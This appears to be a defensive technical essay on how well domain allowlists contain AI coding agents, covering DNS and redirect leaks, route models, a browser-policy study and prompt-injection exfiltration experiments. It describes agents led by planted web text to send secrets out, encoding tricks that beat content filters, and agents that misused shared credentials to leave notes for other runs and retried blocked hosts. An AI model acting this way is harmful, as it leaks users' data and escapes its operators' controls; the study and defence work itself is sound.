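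Anthropic warned in its June 2026 documentation that code in the sandbox could use domain fronting or similar techniques to reach hosts outside the allowlist. For users who need stronger guarantees, it recommended a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, and it said it was working on better isolation of encrypted traffic. Anthropic has since added an experimental decryption option, but it doesn't filter requests, so operators who want filtering still have to supply their own proxy. E2B gives a similar warning about content delivery networks and shared file storage, and suggests using hosts that serve only one customer or routing traffic through a stricter proxy.

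An inspecting proxy presents its own certificate to the program in place of the website's. The program accepts it because the operator has already installed the proxy's certificate authority in the sandbox. The proxy can then decrypt the program's request and refuse it if the host name inside it is not on the allowlist. It can also apply narrower rules, to single pages or types of request. If the request passes, the proxy sends it to the real site over a separate encrypted connection.

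More products now include this. GitHub's pipeline firewall offers it as an option, and Cloudflare announced it for its sandboxes in April 2026, along with allow and deny lists, in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*.

Decryption can break programs that carry their own list of trusted certificate authorities, because they reject the proxy's certificate. E2B names Python's Requests library and Node.js as examples, both common in the projects that agents work on. Anthropic tells macOS users with an inspecting proxy to turn on the enableWeakerNetworkIsolation setting if tools written in Go fail certificate checks. The proxy also handles every password and token in readable form, so a break-in there would expose all of them. GitHub advises operators to turn on decryption only when they need rules for individual addresses.

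Inspection probably isn't worth the trouble for a sandbox with one open-source repository and three package hosts. The case for it is much stronger when the agent can read customer data and the allowlist includes hosts on shared delivery networks.

### Redirects

A server can answer a request with a redirect, which gives the program another address to try. Most programs follow redirects automatically. Large downloads often work this way, with a well-known site redirecting the program to a separate storage host.

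When a program inside the sandbox follows a redirect to another host, it opens a new connection through the proxy, which checks the new name like any other. If the storage host is not on the list, the download fails. The user then sees an unfamiliar name in the error and may be tempted to allow the storage provider's whole domain, with the consequences described above for shared parents. The exact storage host is a better entry if it serves only the files in question.

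The allowlist check can fail when a tool outside the sandbox fetches pages for the agent. The tool might check the first address against the allowlist and then follow redirects without checking again. Many sites have a page, used for tracking clicks, that forwards visitors to any address they supply. If an allowed site has such a page, the agent could use it to reach the rest of the web. To prevent this, the tool should check the destination of every redirect against the full set of rules before following it. If the rules cover paths as well as hosts, this includes redirects within a single host.

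### Lookups that carry data

Before a connection can begin, the Domain Name System (DNS) has to translate the host name into a numeric address. A program sends the name to a server called a resolver, which forwards it to a name server chosen by the domain's owner, so the owner can see which names programs look up. Code in a sandbox can hide data in the name it looks up, and the answer can carry data back. A firewall that blocks every ordinary connection but permits lookups therefore still lets data move slowly in both directions.

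The security company BeyondTrust found such a path in Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs code for AI agents and chatbots. AWS had advertised the service's "Sandbox" network mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that lookups of public names still left the sandbox. The researchers used only these lookups to run commands in the sandbox from outside and copy test files out of Amazon's S3 storage service, while the sandbox reported throughout that it had no network access.

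BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, withdrew it within about two weeks, and told the researchers in December that it would change the documentation instead. When BeyondTrust published on 16 March 2026, AWS replied that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that sandbox mode gives access only to S3 and needs DNS lookups for that access to work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS had clarified its documentation to say that the mode allows DNS resolution. AWS directed customers who wanted full control to VPC mode, which runs the code inside a private network that the customer configures.

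On 15 April, AWS closed the path after all. BeyondTrust confirmed that data could no longer leave through DNS, but the recommendations further down its page still describe the problem as unfixed, as do news reports from March.

Customers had taken "no external access" to mean that lookups were blocked too, and nobody outside AWS had publicly shown otherwise until BeyondTrust tested it. Ram Varadarajan, an executive at the security company Acalvio quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, drew a broader conclusion from the case, that perimeter controls are "architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code. The April fix counts against that conclusion, because AWS was able to close the gap in the perimeter. The damage also depended on permissions. A default role in AWS's starter kit for AgentCore could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and had full access to its stored secrets, far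 more than a program for analysing spreadsheets needs.

In E2B, adding a domain can itself open a path like this. Once an operator's allowlist contains any domain name, E2B also allows traffic to 8.8.8.8, Google's public resolver, so that programs can look names up. The permission covers all traffic to that address, not just lookups. It doesn't appear in the operator's allowlist, and adding the address to the deny list doesn't remove it. To remove it, the operator has to use a separate setting, which can name a different resolver or none. Without a resolver, allowed sites still work if the operator writes their names into a local file, because E2B makes the real connection by name.

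E2B considers an operator-run DNS resolver safer than another public one. It should answer only for names on the allowlist, since a resolver that forwards every query still lets code in the sandbox send data out in the names it looks up. Even with that restriction, a wildcard entry lets the code choose the first part of the name, and whoever runs the domain's name server can read it.

### Allowed names that lead to private addresses

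The owner of a domain decides which IP address it points to, and can choose one inside someone else's private network. If the proxy checks only the name, an allowed public domain could connect the agent to an internal database or a service on the developer's own machine.

Codex therefore checks the address as well. When a user turns on its proxy, Codex refuses any host name that resolves to a local or private address, even if the name is on the allowlist, and any name whose lookup fails or times out. A user who wants the agent to contact a local service has to list that exact address or "localhost", because wildcards do not permit local targets.

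An attacker who controls a domain can try to get around the check through DNS rebinding, which changes the domain's DNS answer between two lookups. The first lookup returns a harmless public address, which the proxy approves. The second, made for the connection itself, returns a private address. OpenAI describes its check as a best effort that reduces this risk without eliminating it. Full protection would require the proxy to connect to the address it checked instead of looking up the domain again. Operators who expect hostile domains should also block private ranges in a firewall below the proxy, where the rule applies to the address the connection actually uses.

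Some firewalls avoid repeated lookups by translating each allowed name into addresses once and then filtering by address. But cloud providers reassign addresses, so one that belonged to an allowed service in the morning could belong to another customer by the evening, while the service has moved to an address that the firewall blocks. OpenAI recommends that people who use its sample firewall for development containers refresh the addresses as often as the DNS records require, or use a firewall that follows lookups itself.

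### Testing what the list blocks

A correct list can still fail because of a bug in the program that applies it. GitLab's security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes such a bug in Anthropic's published sandbox software. When an operator allowed no domains, the strictest possible list, the software did not properly enforce the network limits, and code in the sandbox could make outside requests. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

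A test from inside the sandbox could have revealed this bug, but reading the configuration would not have. A useful test requests a listed host, an unlisted subdomain of the same domain and an unrelated host, and looks up an unlisted name. It is worth repeating after every update to the sandbox software. The tester needs to look for a reply from the server, such as a web page or a status code, and not just an open connection. E2B's firewall, for example, accepts each connection before it checks whether the connection is allowed, so a program in the sandbox may report an open connection to a host it cannot reach.

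## How exposure grows with the length of the list

To judge whether an allowlist is getting too long, an operator has to consider what each host allows and how the hosts work together. Counting entries is a poor measure, because thirty entries for the operator's own documentation sites add less exposure than a single entry for github.com.

### Weighing hosts instead of counting them

*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) addresses the similar problem of comparing the exposure of two software systems. A system's attack surface consists of the resources an attacker could use against it. Manadhata and Wing sorted these resources into methods (the operations a program offers), channels (the connections through which outsiders reach it) and data items (stored data, such as files, that outsiders can read or write).

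Each resource contributes the damage it could do divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. The privilege a method runs with, the protocol of a channel or the type of a data item indicates the damage, and the access rights an attacker must first obtain indicate the effort. Adding the contributions separately for methods, channels and data gives three totals.

The metric applies loosely to an allowlist. The methods are the operations an allowed host accepts, such as downloading a file or posting a comment. The channel is the connection the proxy opens, which is more dangerous if it can carry any kind of request. The data items are whatever the host stores, such as packages, issues and shared documents. The damage depends largely on what the agent can read and which credentials it holds, and the effort depends largely on what an outsider must do to plant text on the host or collect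 data from it.

Suppose an operator scores the damage from a leak of private code at 4. An outsider needs only a free account to receive the code through a public code host, so the effort is 1 and the host's score is 4 (4 ÷ 1). An outsider who wanted to receive it through the operator's own documentation site would have to break into the server and read its logs. If that effort is 8, the site's score is 0.5 (4 ÷ 8), and the code host adds as much exposure as eight such sites. These numbers are invented, but even rough scores would rank the code host far above the documentation site, while a count of entries would treat them as equal.

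Summing the hosts' scores treats each host separately, but the danger of a new host depends partly on which hosts are already on the allowlist. An agent may read a planted instruction from one host and follow it by sending data to another.

### Counting routes

In a simple model, an allowlist with R sources and W sinks gives an attacker R × W possible routes, because the attacker can plant an instruction at any source and have the agent send data to any sink. A source is a host where the agent can read an outsider's text or code, and a sink is one where an outsider can collect what the agent sends. A host that is both a source and a sink counts toward R and W, and can provide a complete route by itself.

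For a list with four sources and three sinks, the effect of one more host depends on its type:

| New host | Sources | Sinks | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Neither source nor sink | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Source only | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sink only | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 20 |

A host that is both a source and a sink adds R + W + 1 routes: one for each existing sink, one for each existing source, and one that uses only the new host. That is eight routes here, but it would be 21 on a list with ten sources and ten sinks. If every host on a list is both, the number of routes is the square of the number of hosts, so doubling the list quadruples the routes.

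The model leaves out instructions that reach the agent without passing through an allowed host. The project's own files may contain them, or a user may paste in a harmful prompt, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials. A misbehaving agent needs no planted instruction. The count should therefore include at least one source that no change to the list can remove. With that correction, the list above starts with 5 × 3 = 15 routes. Three routes remain even after all four listed sources are removed, so only removing the three sinks brings the count to zero.

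Routes also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. A route that starts from a popular package's README will reach more agents than one that starts from an obscure forum. The route count is best for comparing two versions of the same list. It covers only leaks, so it misses other kinds of damage. For example, a cloud provider's management interface might add few routes but let an agent with the right key delete a company's servers.

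### The first sink matters most

A list with four sources and no sinks has no routes. Adding one sink creates four routes, and adding a second brings the total to eight. Without a sink, planted text can mislead the agent but can't get data out through the list. The first sink makes a leak possible, while the second only gives the attacker an alternative.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers a model with a hidden malicious behaviour that is set off by a trigger. Such a model can leak data only if five conditions all hold: the agent has access to a secret, the trigger occurs, the agent has the authority to act, the sandbox permits a path out, and an adversary can receive or decode the result. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. The same reasoning applies to prompt injection, with the planted text as the trigger. An operator has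 little control over the trigger, since anyone can write a malicious README, but decides which paths out to permit.

Some designs deliberately keep sandboxes below the threshold. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a security architecture for agents on Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines) and calls network policy the most direct way to stop exfiltration. The agent program can contact only the cluster's DNS service, a gateway to its tools and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model's API. The separate sandbox where generated code runs usually gets no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the traffic should require approval and go through a proxy that inspects it.

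PromptArmor likewise expects exfiltration to fail in most cases when a tricked agent cannot reach an attacker-controlled domain. But it is hard to know that a list gives an attacker no way to receive data, since a private account on an allowed service or a DNS lookup can provide one.

Later sinks still matter because a code host might suspend the attacker's account or limit the size of uploads, and the attacker could then use a second sink. They also make it harder to get back below the threshold, because the operator has to close every sink.

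This can mislead anyone who reviews additions one at a time. Suppose a list already contains a public code host and a user asks for a file-sharing service. The reviewer can fairly reply that an agent could already leak data through the code host, so the new service changes little. The same reply works for each later request. Each answer is reasonable, but the list grows without anyone asking whether it should have included any domain that can receive leaked data.

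The existing sink is therefore the entry to question. Often the operator didn't choose it. It may have come with a preset, or the vendor may have added it for its own product, as with the Anthropic API in the Cowork leak that Willison described. If the operator can remove or restrict that entry, the decision on the next request for a sink matters again. If the work depends on the entry, the reviewer at least knows that the list cannot prevent leaks and that the sandbox should hold nothing worth stealing.

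### When nobody knows which hosts are safe

The route count depends on the reviewer classifying every host correctly, but a documentation site may have a comment form that nobody noticed, and a download server may accept uploads under another path. A second model treats such classification errors as a matter of chance.

Suppose each host has a probability p of offering an attacker a usable route, and that the hosts are independent of one another. One host is then safe with probability 1 − p. All n hosts on a list are safe with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one offers a route is therefore

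1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for agent allowlists. The middle row of this table assumes 2%, and the other rows show how much the result depends on that assumption. The list lengths of 71 and 205 come from real lists. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset has 71 entries, and *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed list of 205 domains to test coding agents under security restrictions.

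| Assumed p | 5 hosts | 20 hosts | 71 hosts | 205 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 30% | 64% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 76% | 98% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

If each host has a 2% chance of providing an opening, a list is more likely than not to contain one once it reaches 35 hosts. A reviewer who is right about 98 hosts in 100 is careful, but a list of preset length would still probably contain a mistake. These figures are the chance that an opening exists, not the chance of an attack. An attacker would still have to find the opening and get an instruction to an agent with something to steal.

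The formula also shows why adding a host to a long list seems to add little risk. With p at 2%, the first host raises the chance of an opening by two percentage points. A host added to a list of 71 is no safer, but it raises the chance by only about half a point because the list probably has an opening already.

Real hosts have different probabilities, so the general formula gives each host its own p, multiplies together all the values of 1 − p, and subtracts the product from 1. A known sink has a p of 1, which makes the product zero and the chance of an opening 100%, whatever else is on the list. OpenAI's preset includes github.com, a known sink, so the 76% in the table applies only to a hypothetical list of the same length. The formula is mainly useful for the hosts that remain after the operator has dealt with the known sinks.

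Assuming that the entries are independent is a bigger problem. Many entries run on shared infrastructure, so whatever makes one host usable as an opening often makes its neighbours usable too. Twelve entries for parts of GitHub are closer to one chance of an opening than to twelve. If each host has a 2% chance of providing an opening, twelve independent hosts have about a 22% chance of providing at least one, but twelve that always behave alike have only a 2% chance. If those twelve do fail, they all fail together, so removing one entry doesn't help.

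Wildcards cause the opposite error. An entry such as *.amazonaws.com adds only one to n but covers hosts belonging to many customers. An operator using the formula should group entries by the service behind them and treat any shared cloud wildcard as a known sink.

### Services behind the listed hosts

Both models count only hosts on the list, but an allowed service may contact others. To find the sandbox's full reach, an operator would start with the allowed hosts, add every system they can contact, and repeat this for each new system until no more turn up. Mathematicians call the result a transitive closure.

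An allowlist might have two entries, a static documentation site and an internal package mirror. The documentation site contacts no other systems. The mirror can contact two public registries and the company's login server, which can contact the payroll database. The closure, meaning every system that can be reached directly or through another, therefore contains six systems. If an allowed service will fetch any web address on request, the closure includes most of the public web, so the length of the list hardly matters.

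For every entry, an operator should trace the links an agent can use without a break-in, such as a service's page-fetching feature. Links that work only after a takeover, like the path from the mirror to the payroll database, are worth tracing at least for internal services that hold passwords.

Incidents in 2026 involved both kinds of link. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs how agents under evaluation wrote thousands of pages to a stranger's public wiki, and concludes that their allowlist failed because hosts on it would fetch other addresses for them. The July break-in at Hugging Face began with flaws in a package mirror. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) notes that agents had already used that mirror's shared credentials to build a message board, where they left notes for agents in other runs.

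The message board shows that the route model should also count other agents as outsiders. The mirror was both a source and a sink for the agents, because each could read what another had written. A reviewer would probably have called it neither, since no stranger could read it. Houlamy and colleagues conclude that a policy that restricts only destinations prevents neither kind of misuse, since both went through a permitted service. None of the evaluation frameworks they compared, including their own, fully prevents agents from misusing the access they have.

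### A large measurement from web browsers

No study has measured how exposure varies with the length of an agent's allowlist. The closest large measurement comes from web browsers, where sites have long used domain lists to defend against cross-site scripting. In that attack, an outsider inserts a script into a site's page, and the visitor's browser runs it as if the site had written it. To prevent this, a site can use a content security policy, as Salesforce did for images, to list the hosts its pages may load scripts from. The browser should then refuse to load a script from any other host, even if an attacker has inserted a reference to it.

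In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues examined how well these lists worked. They searched a Google index of about 106 billion web addresses and found policies on more than 1.6 million hosts. Many were copies, including one policy for small shops on Alibaba that appeared on over 600,000 host names. Removing the duplicates left 26,011 distinct policies.

They then looked for allowed hosts that would let attackers run scripts of their choice. Their automated check covered two common features, JSONP and AngularJS. JSONP is an older method of sharing data between sites, in which the server returns a small script and the requester chooses part of its text. AngularJS is a programming library that can execute instructions it finds in a page. They found JSONP on 194,908 domains and copies of AngularJS on 101,330. A policy's list was unsafe if it included even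 one of these domains.

| Group of policies | Policies | Unsafe host on the list | Bypassable for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced and aimed at cross-site scripting | 22,425 | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict policies among these | 2,437 | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The study's best-known figure, 94.72%, overstates the problem with lists, because most of these policies also had a setting that lets scripts written directly into the page run. That setting defeats the protection no matter which hosts are allowed. The strict policies had neither this setting nor a wildcard for the whole web, but about two in five still allowed an unsafe host. Weichselbaum and colleagues regard the figures for unsafe lists as lower bounds, because their check missed weaknesses specific to individual applications.

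The median policy allowed 12 hosts and the longest allowed 512. The researchers found that very short lists were "still quite safe" and longer ones much less so. They could bypass 94.8% of policies with 12 entries. It's unclear how much of that figure is due to the lists. The paper presents it as a result about lists, but the graph's label uses the paper's term for policies that can be bypassed for any reason, and the figure is almost identical to the rate for all policies.

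The general pattern matches the probability formula, in that very short lists are safe and exposure then rises rapidly with length. Under that formula, 94.8% at 12 hosts would require a p of about 22%. If the strict policies also had around 12 hosts each, which the paper doesn't report, their 41.65% would imply a p of about 4%. Both are higher than the 2% assumed above, though neither is an estimate for agents.

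The study also shows that the assumption of independence can be badly wrong. The same few hosts appeared on many lists, and 14 of the 15 most common had a usable weakness, two of them only in combination with another setting. One of these hosts, *.googleapis.com, was in more than a quarter of all policies. Longer lists were more dangerous partly because they were more likely to include one of these popular hosts, and a single weak host was enough to defeat a policy.

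The ten hosts most useful to an attacker were enough to bypass 68% of all policies. If their owners had removed every JSONP and AngularJS weakness, attackers could still have used the remaining hosts to bypass 66% of policies, because the lists had so many alternatives.

### What replaced the lists

In February 2015, Google adopted a policy based on allowed hosts for Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. The developers tried to keep the list narrow, but changes in the application and its libraries kept breaking it, and they had to make major revisions five times that year. The list grew to 15 long paths, at least one of which led to a JSONP weakness that undermined the whole policy.

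Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that sites approve individual scripts instead of hosts. The server generates a random value, called a nonce, for each page it sends and attaches it to every approved script. The browser runs only scripts with the right value, which an attacker cannot guess. An addition called strict-dynamic lets an approved script load further scripts and makes the browser ignore the list of hosts.

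By the time the paper appeared, Chrome and Opera supported strict-dynamic, and the draft of the next version of the standard included it. Google had moved Maps Activities to the new method and had not needed to change the policy since. It had also deployed the method on other products, including Google Photos and the Cloud Console. A follow-up HITB talk, *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!* (2017), again recommended nonces or hashes (fingerprints of approved scripts) together with strict-dynamic, and described the method as far easier to deploy than host lists.

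### Where the comparison fails

The browser study strongly supports one claim about agents, that a host can be dangerous on an allowlist even when nothing is wrong with the host itself. JSONP was a normal feature, harmless to the sites that offered it, so their owners had no reason to remove it. Similarly, the operators of a package registry have no reason to stop accepting uploads just because the registry is on an agent's allowlist.

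The percentages for browser script allowlists do not apply to agent allowlists. An attacker who can already insert text into a web page needs only one unsafe host on the list to run a script in that page, and the browser will run it every time. An agent may ignore a planted instruction, and it can leak data only if it has both something secret to send and somewhere to send it. But the browser attack requires a particular technical weakness on an allowed host, while an agent can leak data through an ordinary upload to a stranger's account. Script allowlists also tend to contain advertising, analytics and code-delivery hosts, which have little in common with the package hosts on a typical agent's list.

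Nonces don't transfer directly to agents either. A nonce works because the site's developers decide in advance which scripts belong on the page, and an attacker cannot add the nonce to other scripts. An agent composes its requests as it works. If it could attach a secret value to the requests it considered legitimate, a tricked agent would attach it to harmful ones too, so something outside the agent has to decide which requests are acceptable.

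### What researchers have measured for agents

The test by Davidovich and colleagues comes closest to measuring agent allowlists, but it used a single list and studied how restrictions affect the agents' work. Its strictest condition also limited file access and privileges. The test therefore cannot show how the risk of a leak would change if the list had 20 domains instead of 205.

There is little research on this subject. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only one paper under network egress control. That paper describes two firewalls that filter the messages agents exchange and the detail in what they send out, which is a different problem from choosing domains.

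A study like the one from 2016 would be harder to do for agents. Websites send their policies to every visitor, so a search engine can collect millions of them. Operators keep their agents' allowlists private, so outsiders can see little more than the presets that vendors publish. Researchers could still classify the hosts on those presets as sources and sinks and test how many accept data for a stranger's account. They could then replace the assumed p with a measured one, at least for the entries that many users share.

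## What a short list protects and what it costs in finished work

Some experiments on agents test whether a domain list stops a leak after an agent has followed a planted instruction. One large benchmark study measures how much work agents fail to finish, and how much more they spend, when they can contact only listed domains.

### A list against a planted instruction

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that automatically fetched any web page its user mentioned. It used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model from 2024. The user always asked for a summary of a page that contained an instruction to send private data to an attacker's server. They put the private data in the text the model could see so that leaks would be easy to measure.

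The experiment varied where the instruction appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page through redirects, and whether the instruction told it to send the data whole or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations ran 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of the successful attacks its answer to the user looked normal. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server.

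The researchers then tested defences on one combination that had succeeded every time, again with 30 runs each. One defence was to harden the system prompt, the standing text that a product gives its model before the user's request, by adding an instruction never to follow instructions from web content.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got through |
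|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

With so few runs, the percentages for the prompts are rough, but neither prompt came close to stopping the leaks. The 66.7% is 20 runs out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 81%. The further drop to 17 runs when the researchers added tags could be chance.

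The allowlist's zero is more certain because any working filter would have blocked the requests, but that also limits its value as evidence. The list had four domains, and Lan and colleagues put the attacker's server on a domain "chosen to be unambiguously outside a reasonable allowlist". The model tried to send the data in all 30 runs and the list stopped it each time, so the protection did not depend on the model's judgment. The test provides no evidence about leaks through an allowed host, such as an upload to a stranger's account. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers could use compromised legitimate sites, subdomain takeovers or open redirects on trusted sites.

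They also tested filters that looked for suspicious addresses or for secrets in the request. These let nothing through either, but the results are harder to trust. The address filter blocked any path containing the word "collect", and the paper's sample attack used such a path. With the filter for random-looking strings, the agent made no attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings while the filter was active, but do not explain how it could have known about the filter.

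*Silent Egress* left out attacks through allowed hosts, but *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) includes them. It describes a system that confines coding agents and controls where each can send data. Two attacks still succeeded in its tests, both by sending a secret through an endpoint that the rules allowed. The paper proposes tracking sensitive data from the file to the outgoing request, or making sure that no single process has both a secret and a way to send it out. The tests used scripted requests instead of a working agent, so they show that a secret could leave this way but not how often a model would send one.

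### Checking the destination or the content

An operator who cannot remove a sink might hope to inspect what the agent sends there. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether this can replace a destination list. The agent in the test had to summarise a page while holding a fake secret that it was allowed to send to only one trusted host. Its tools recorded each request without sending anything. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when the page was clean and leaked it when the page contained the attack.

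OpenAI's 2024 model gpt-4o leaked nothing in any of ten categories when the attacks were openly worded. But when the same request was disguised as a routine step, such as filling in a checksum or a configuration value, it leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial with two of the wordings.

In another version, the attacker's host had a name resembling the trusted one, and the model leaked in 70% of trials. An exact allowlist entry would not match the lookalike name, but a user who saw it in an approval prompt could make the same mistake as the model.

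Rahman and Kim next filtered outgoing requests for the text of the secret. The filter stopped attacks that sent the secret as plain text but was nearly useless when the planted instruction told the model to encode it first. Across all the attacks, including a plain-text version, the success rate was 57% without the filter and 50% with it. An improved filter that could undo the expected encodings cut the rate to zero. The researchers then tried a simple letter-substitution cipher that this filter couldn't undo, and the secret leaked in every trial.

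A destination check doesn't read the content, so encoding the secret or splitting it into pieces makes no difference. Rahman and Kim give the allowlist a leak rate of 0% "by construction", meaning it follows from the definition of a leak and needed no measurement. This result holds only because the attacker could not read from the one permitted host.

The destination check also blocks legitimate requests to other hosts, so Rahman and Kim recommend it only where the operator can name every destination in advance. Their single-step test could not show how often real work meets that condition.

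Where destinations have to stay open, Rahman and Kim suggest separating the secret from the untrusted text. They tested a design in which a planner holds the secret and a separate reader sees the page, so neither has access to both. None of the 80 disguised attacks succeeded, and 9 of 10 summaries of clean pages were still usable. Summarizing suits this design because the plan does not depend on what the page says. They expect a larger drop in usable results on tasks where it does.

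*NetInjectBench* (2026), a study of agents that manage computer networks, found a similar pattern. Undefended agents chose unsafe actions in 82.5% of attacks. Safety instructions in the prompt lowered this to 25.6%, and a static allowlist lowered it to 5%. The paper warns that the 5% has to be read together with how well the agent could still make approved changes. This allowlist governed the agent's actions instead of its destinations, but the warning also applies to domain lists, since a list that refused everything would reduce unsafe actions to zero.

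The high attack rates in these experiments are not reliable estimates for current products. The experiments with web pages used small or older models, and Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 suggest that newer models resist better. In 2026, the ChatGPT product resisted all 48 of Rahman and Kim's valid attempts, for reasons they could not determine.

### Twelve agents and 205 domains

The best evidence on how much work an allowlist keeps agents from finishing comes from the *Permission Denied* study. Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds security limits to an existing test of coding agents. They used it with Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program, repairing a code repository or training a text classifier.

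They tested 12 models, each in a harness, which is the program that lets a model run commands (Claude Code and Codex are examples). Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three levels, for a total of 3,204 runs per level:

- **No limits:** the agent had root privileges (full administrator rights), an open network and a writable file system.
- **No root:** the agent ran as an ordinary user, with the network and files still open.
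- **All limits:** the agent could contact only 205 domains, could write only to a few folders, and had even fewer privileges.

The researchers adapted the domain list from Anthropic's default list for cloud sessions and did not tailor it to the tasks. Terminal-Bench supplies a reference solution for each task, and 36 of these solutions needed the network. Together they used 30 domains, and only 9 of those were on the list.

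Only one task was impossible solely because the other 21 domains were left off the allowlist. It required a count based on a particular file from Hugging Face, and no allowed host had a copy. Six more tasks were impossible because their instructions required the agent to write to protected folders.

The other 82 tasks could still be solved. For 50 of them the reference solution worked unchanged, and for the remaining 32 the researchers wrote a new one that respected the limits. According to their table of these solutions, file and privilege limits alone had broken 15 of the originals, and a mixture of network and other limits had broken 11. The network limit alone had broken six:

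| Task | What the reference solution tried to fetch | What worked instead |
|---|---|---|
| cobol-modernization | A COBOL compiler from a Debian mirror | Nothing; the task didn't need the download |
| log-summary-date-ranges | Basic text tools from a Debian mirror | Nothing; the task didn't need the download |
| gcode-to-text | Text-recognition software from a Debian mirror | Packages from conda-forge and PyPI, and data from GitHub |
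| hf-model-inference | A language model from Hugging Face | An identical copy in Amazon's file storage |
| mteb-retrieve | A text-search model from Hugging Face | Identical copies on GitHub |
| protein-assembly | Protein data from two scientific databases | An archive in Amazon's file storage, and packages from PyPI |

So in two of the six cases, a user who approved the blocked host would have added an entry with no benefit. In the other four, the substitute came at least partly from GitHub or Amazon's file storage, which the list covered with github.com, several related names and *.amazonaws.com. The missing domains were easy to replace partly because the list already included these sinks. A list without sinks would have lacked these four substitutes.

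Substitutes also carry their own risk. The researchers made sure their copies of the two models were identical to the originals, but an agent looking for a way around a refusal might accept a stranger's altered copy, especially if nobody told it to check.

### How much work the agents lost

A substitute helps only if the agent finds it in time. The table shows the results for the 82 solvable tasks, averaged over all 12 combinations.

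| Outcome | No limits | No root | All limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Success fell by 7.4 points in all. Of those, 5.6 points came when the agents lost root privileges, while the network was still fully open. The other 1.8 points came at the step that added the allowlist, along with file limits and further privilege limits. Davidovich and colleagues did not test the allowlist by itself, so its share of the 1.8 points is unknown.

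The order of the steps also matters, because an agent without root privileges already cannot install software in the usual system folders. Some tasks that a blocked download would have spoiled may therefore have failed earlier, when the agent lost those privileges. Imposing the list on an agent that keeps root privileges might cause a drop of more than 1.8 points.

The difference is also small enough that it may be partly due to chance. A rough calculation that treats all the runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about four points. Results for individual models varied more. Before the researchers corrected several faulty checks, Kimi K3 did 5.7 points worse with all the limits than with only root access removed, while Claude Fable 5 did 3.3 points better. Four of the 12 combinations improved, which is hard to explain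 except by chance, because the extra limits gave the agents nothing new.

Someone could easily blame the allowlist for a failure that had another cause. One task required a statistical package for R, a programming language whose main package registry, CRAN, was not on the list. In 31 of 36 runs, the agents' requests to CRAN's main mirrors failed. The agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in an allowed Ubuntu repository. They did the statistics correctly in nearly every run, but every run failed because they had installed the package where a second program could not find it.

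Without limits, 89% of runs on this task had succeeded. A user who saw the refused requests and the failed result would probably have added CRAN to the list. That would have saved the agents some searching, but the task would probably still have failed because the system folders were read-only.

### Repeated requests and expensive detours

Agents seldom gave up when the proxy refused a host. Davidovich and colleagues had complete logs for 2,051 of the runs with all limits, and 500 of these included at least one network refusal. Those 500 runs averaged 10.5 refusals each, and one run had 171. The researchers estimated that 62% of the refusals were repeated requests to a destination the proxy had already blocked in the same run.

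Package installers often retry a download automatically, and the logs don't show whether the installer or the model initiated a retry, so these numbers aren't evidence that the agents were deliberately testing the allowlist. The refusals were also concentrated in a few tasks. Ten refusals for one host may come from a single failed installation, so the count is a poor measure of how much the agent needs the host.

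The wording of the refusal may have contributed. The proxy returned only the error code 403, and nobody had told the agents about the limits. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide, warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. It recommends that the message name the person or rule behind the refusal and state that the action did not take place. It leaves open whether a model will still try the same action in another form. A clear message takes very little effort to write, so it is worth trying before adding a domain just to stop the errors.

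Persistence took time and money even when the agents succeeded. When the researchers compared successful runs of the same combination on the same task, runs with all the limits took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) than runs with none.

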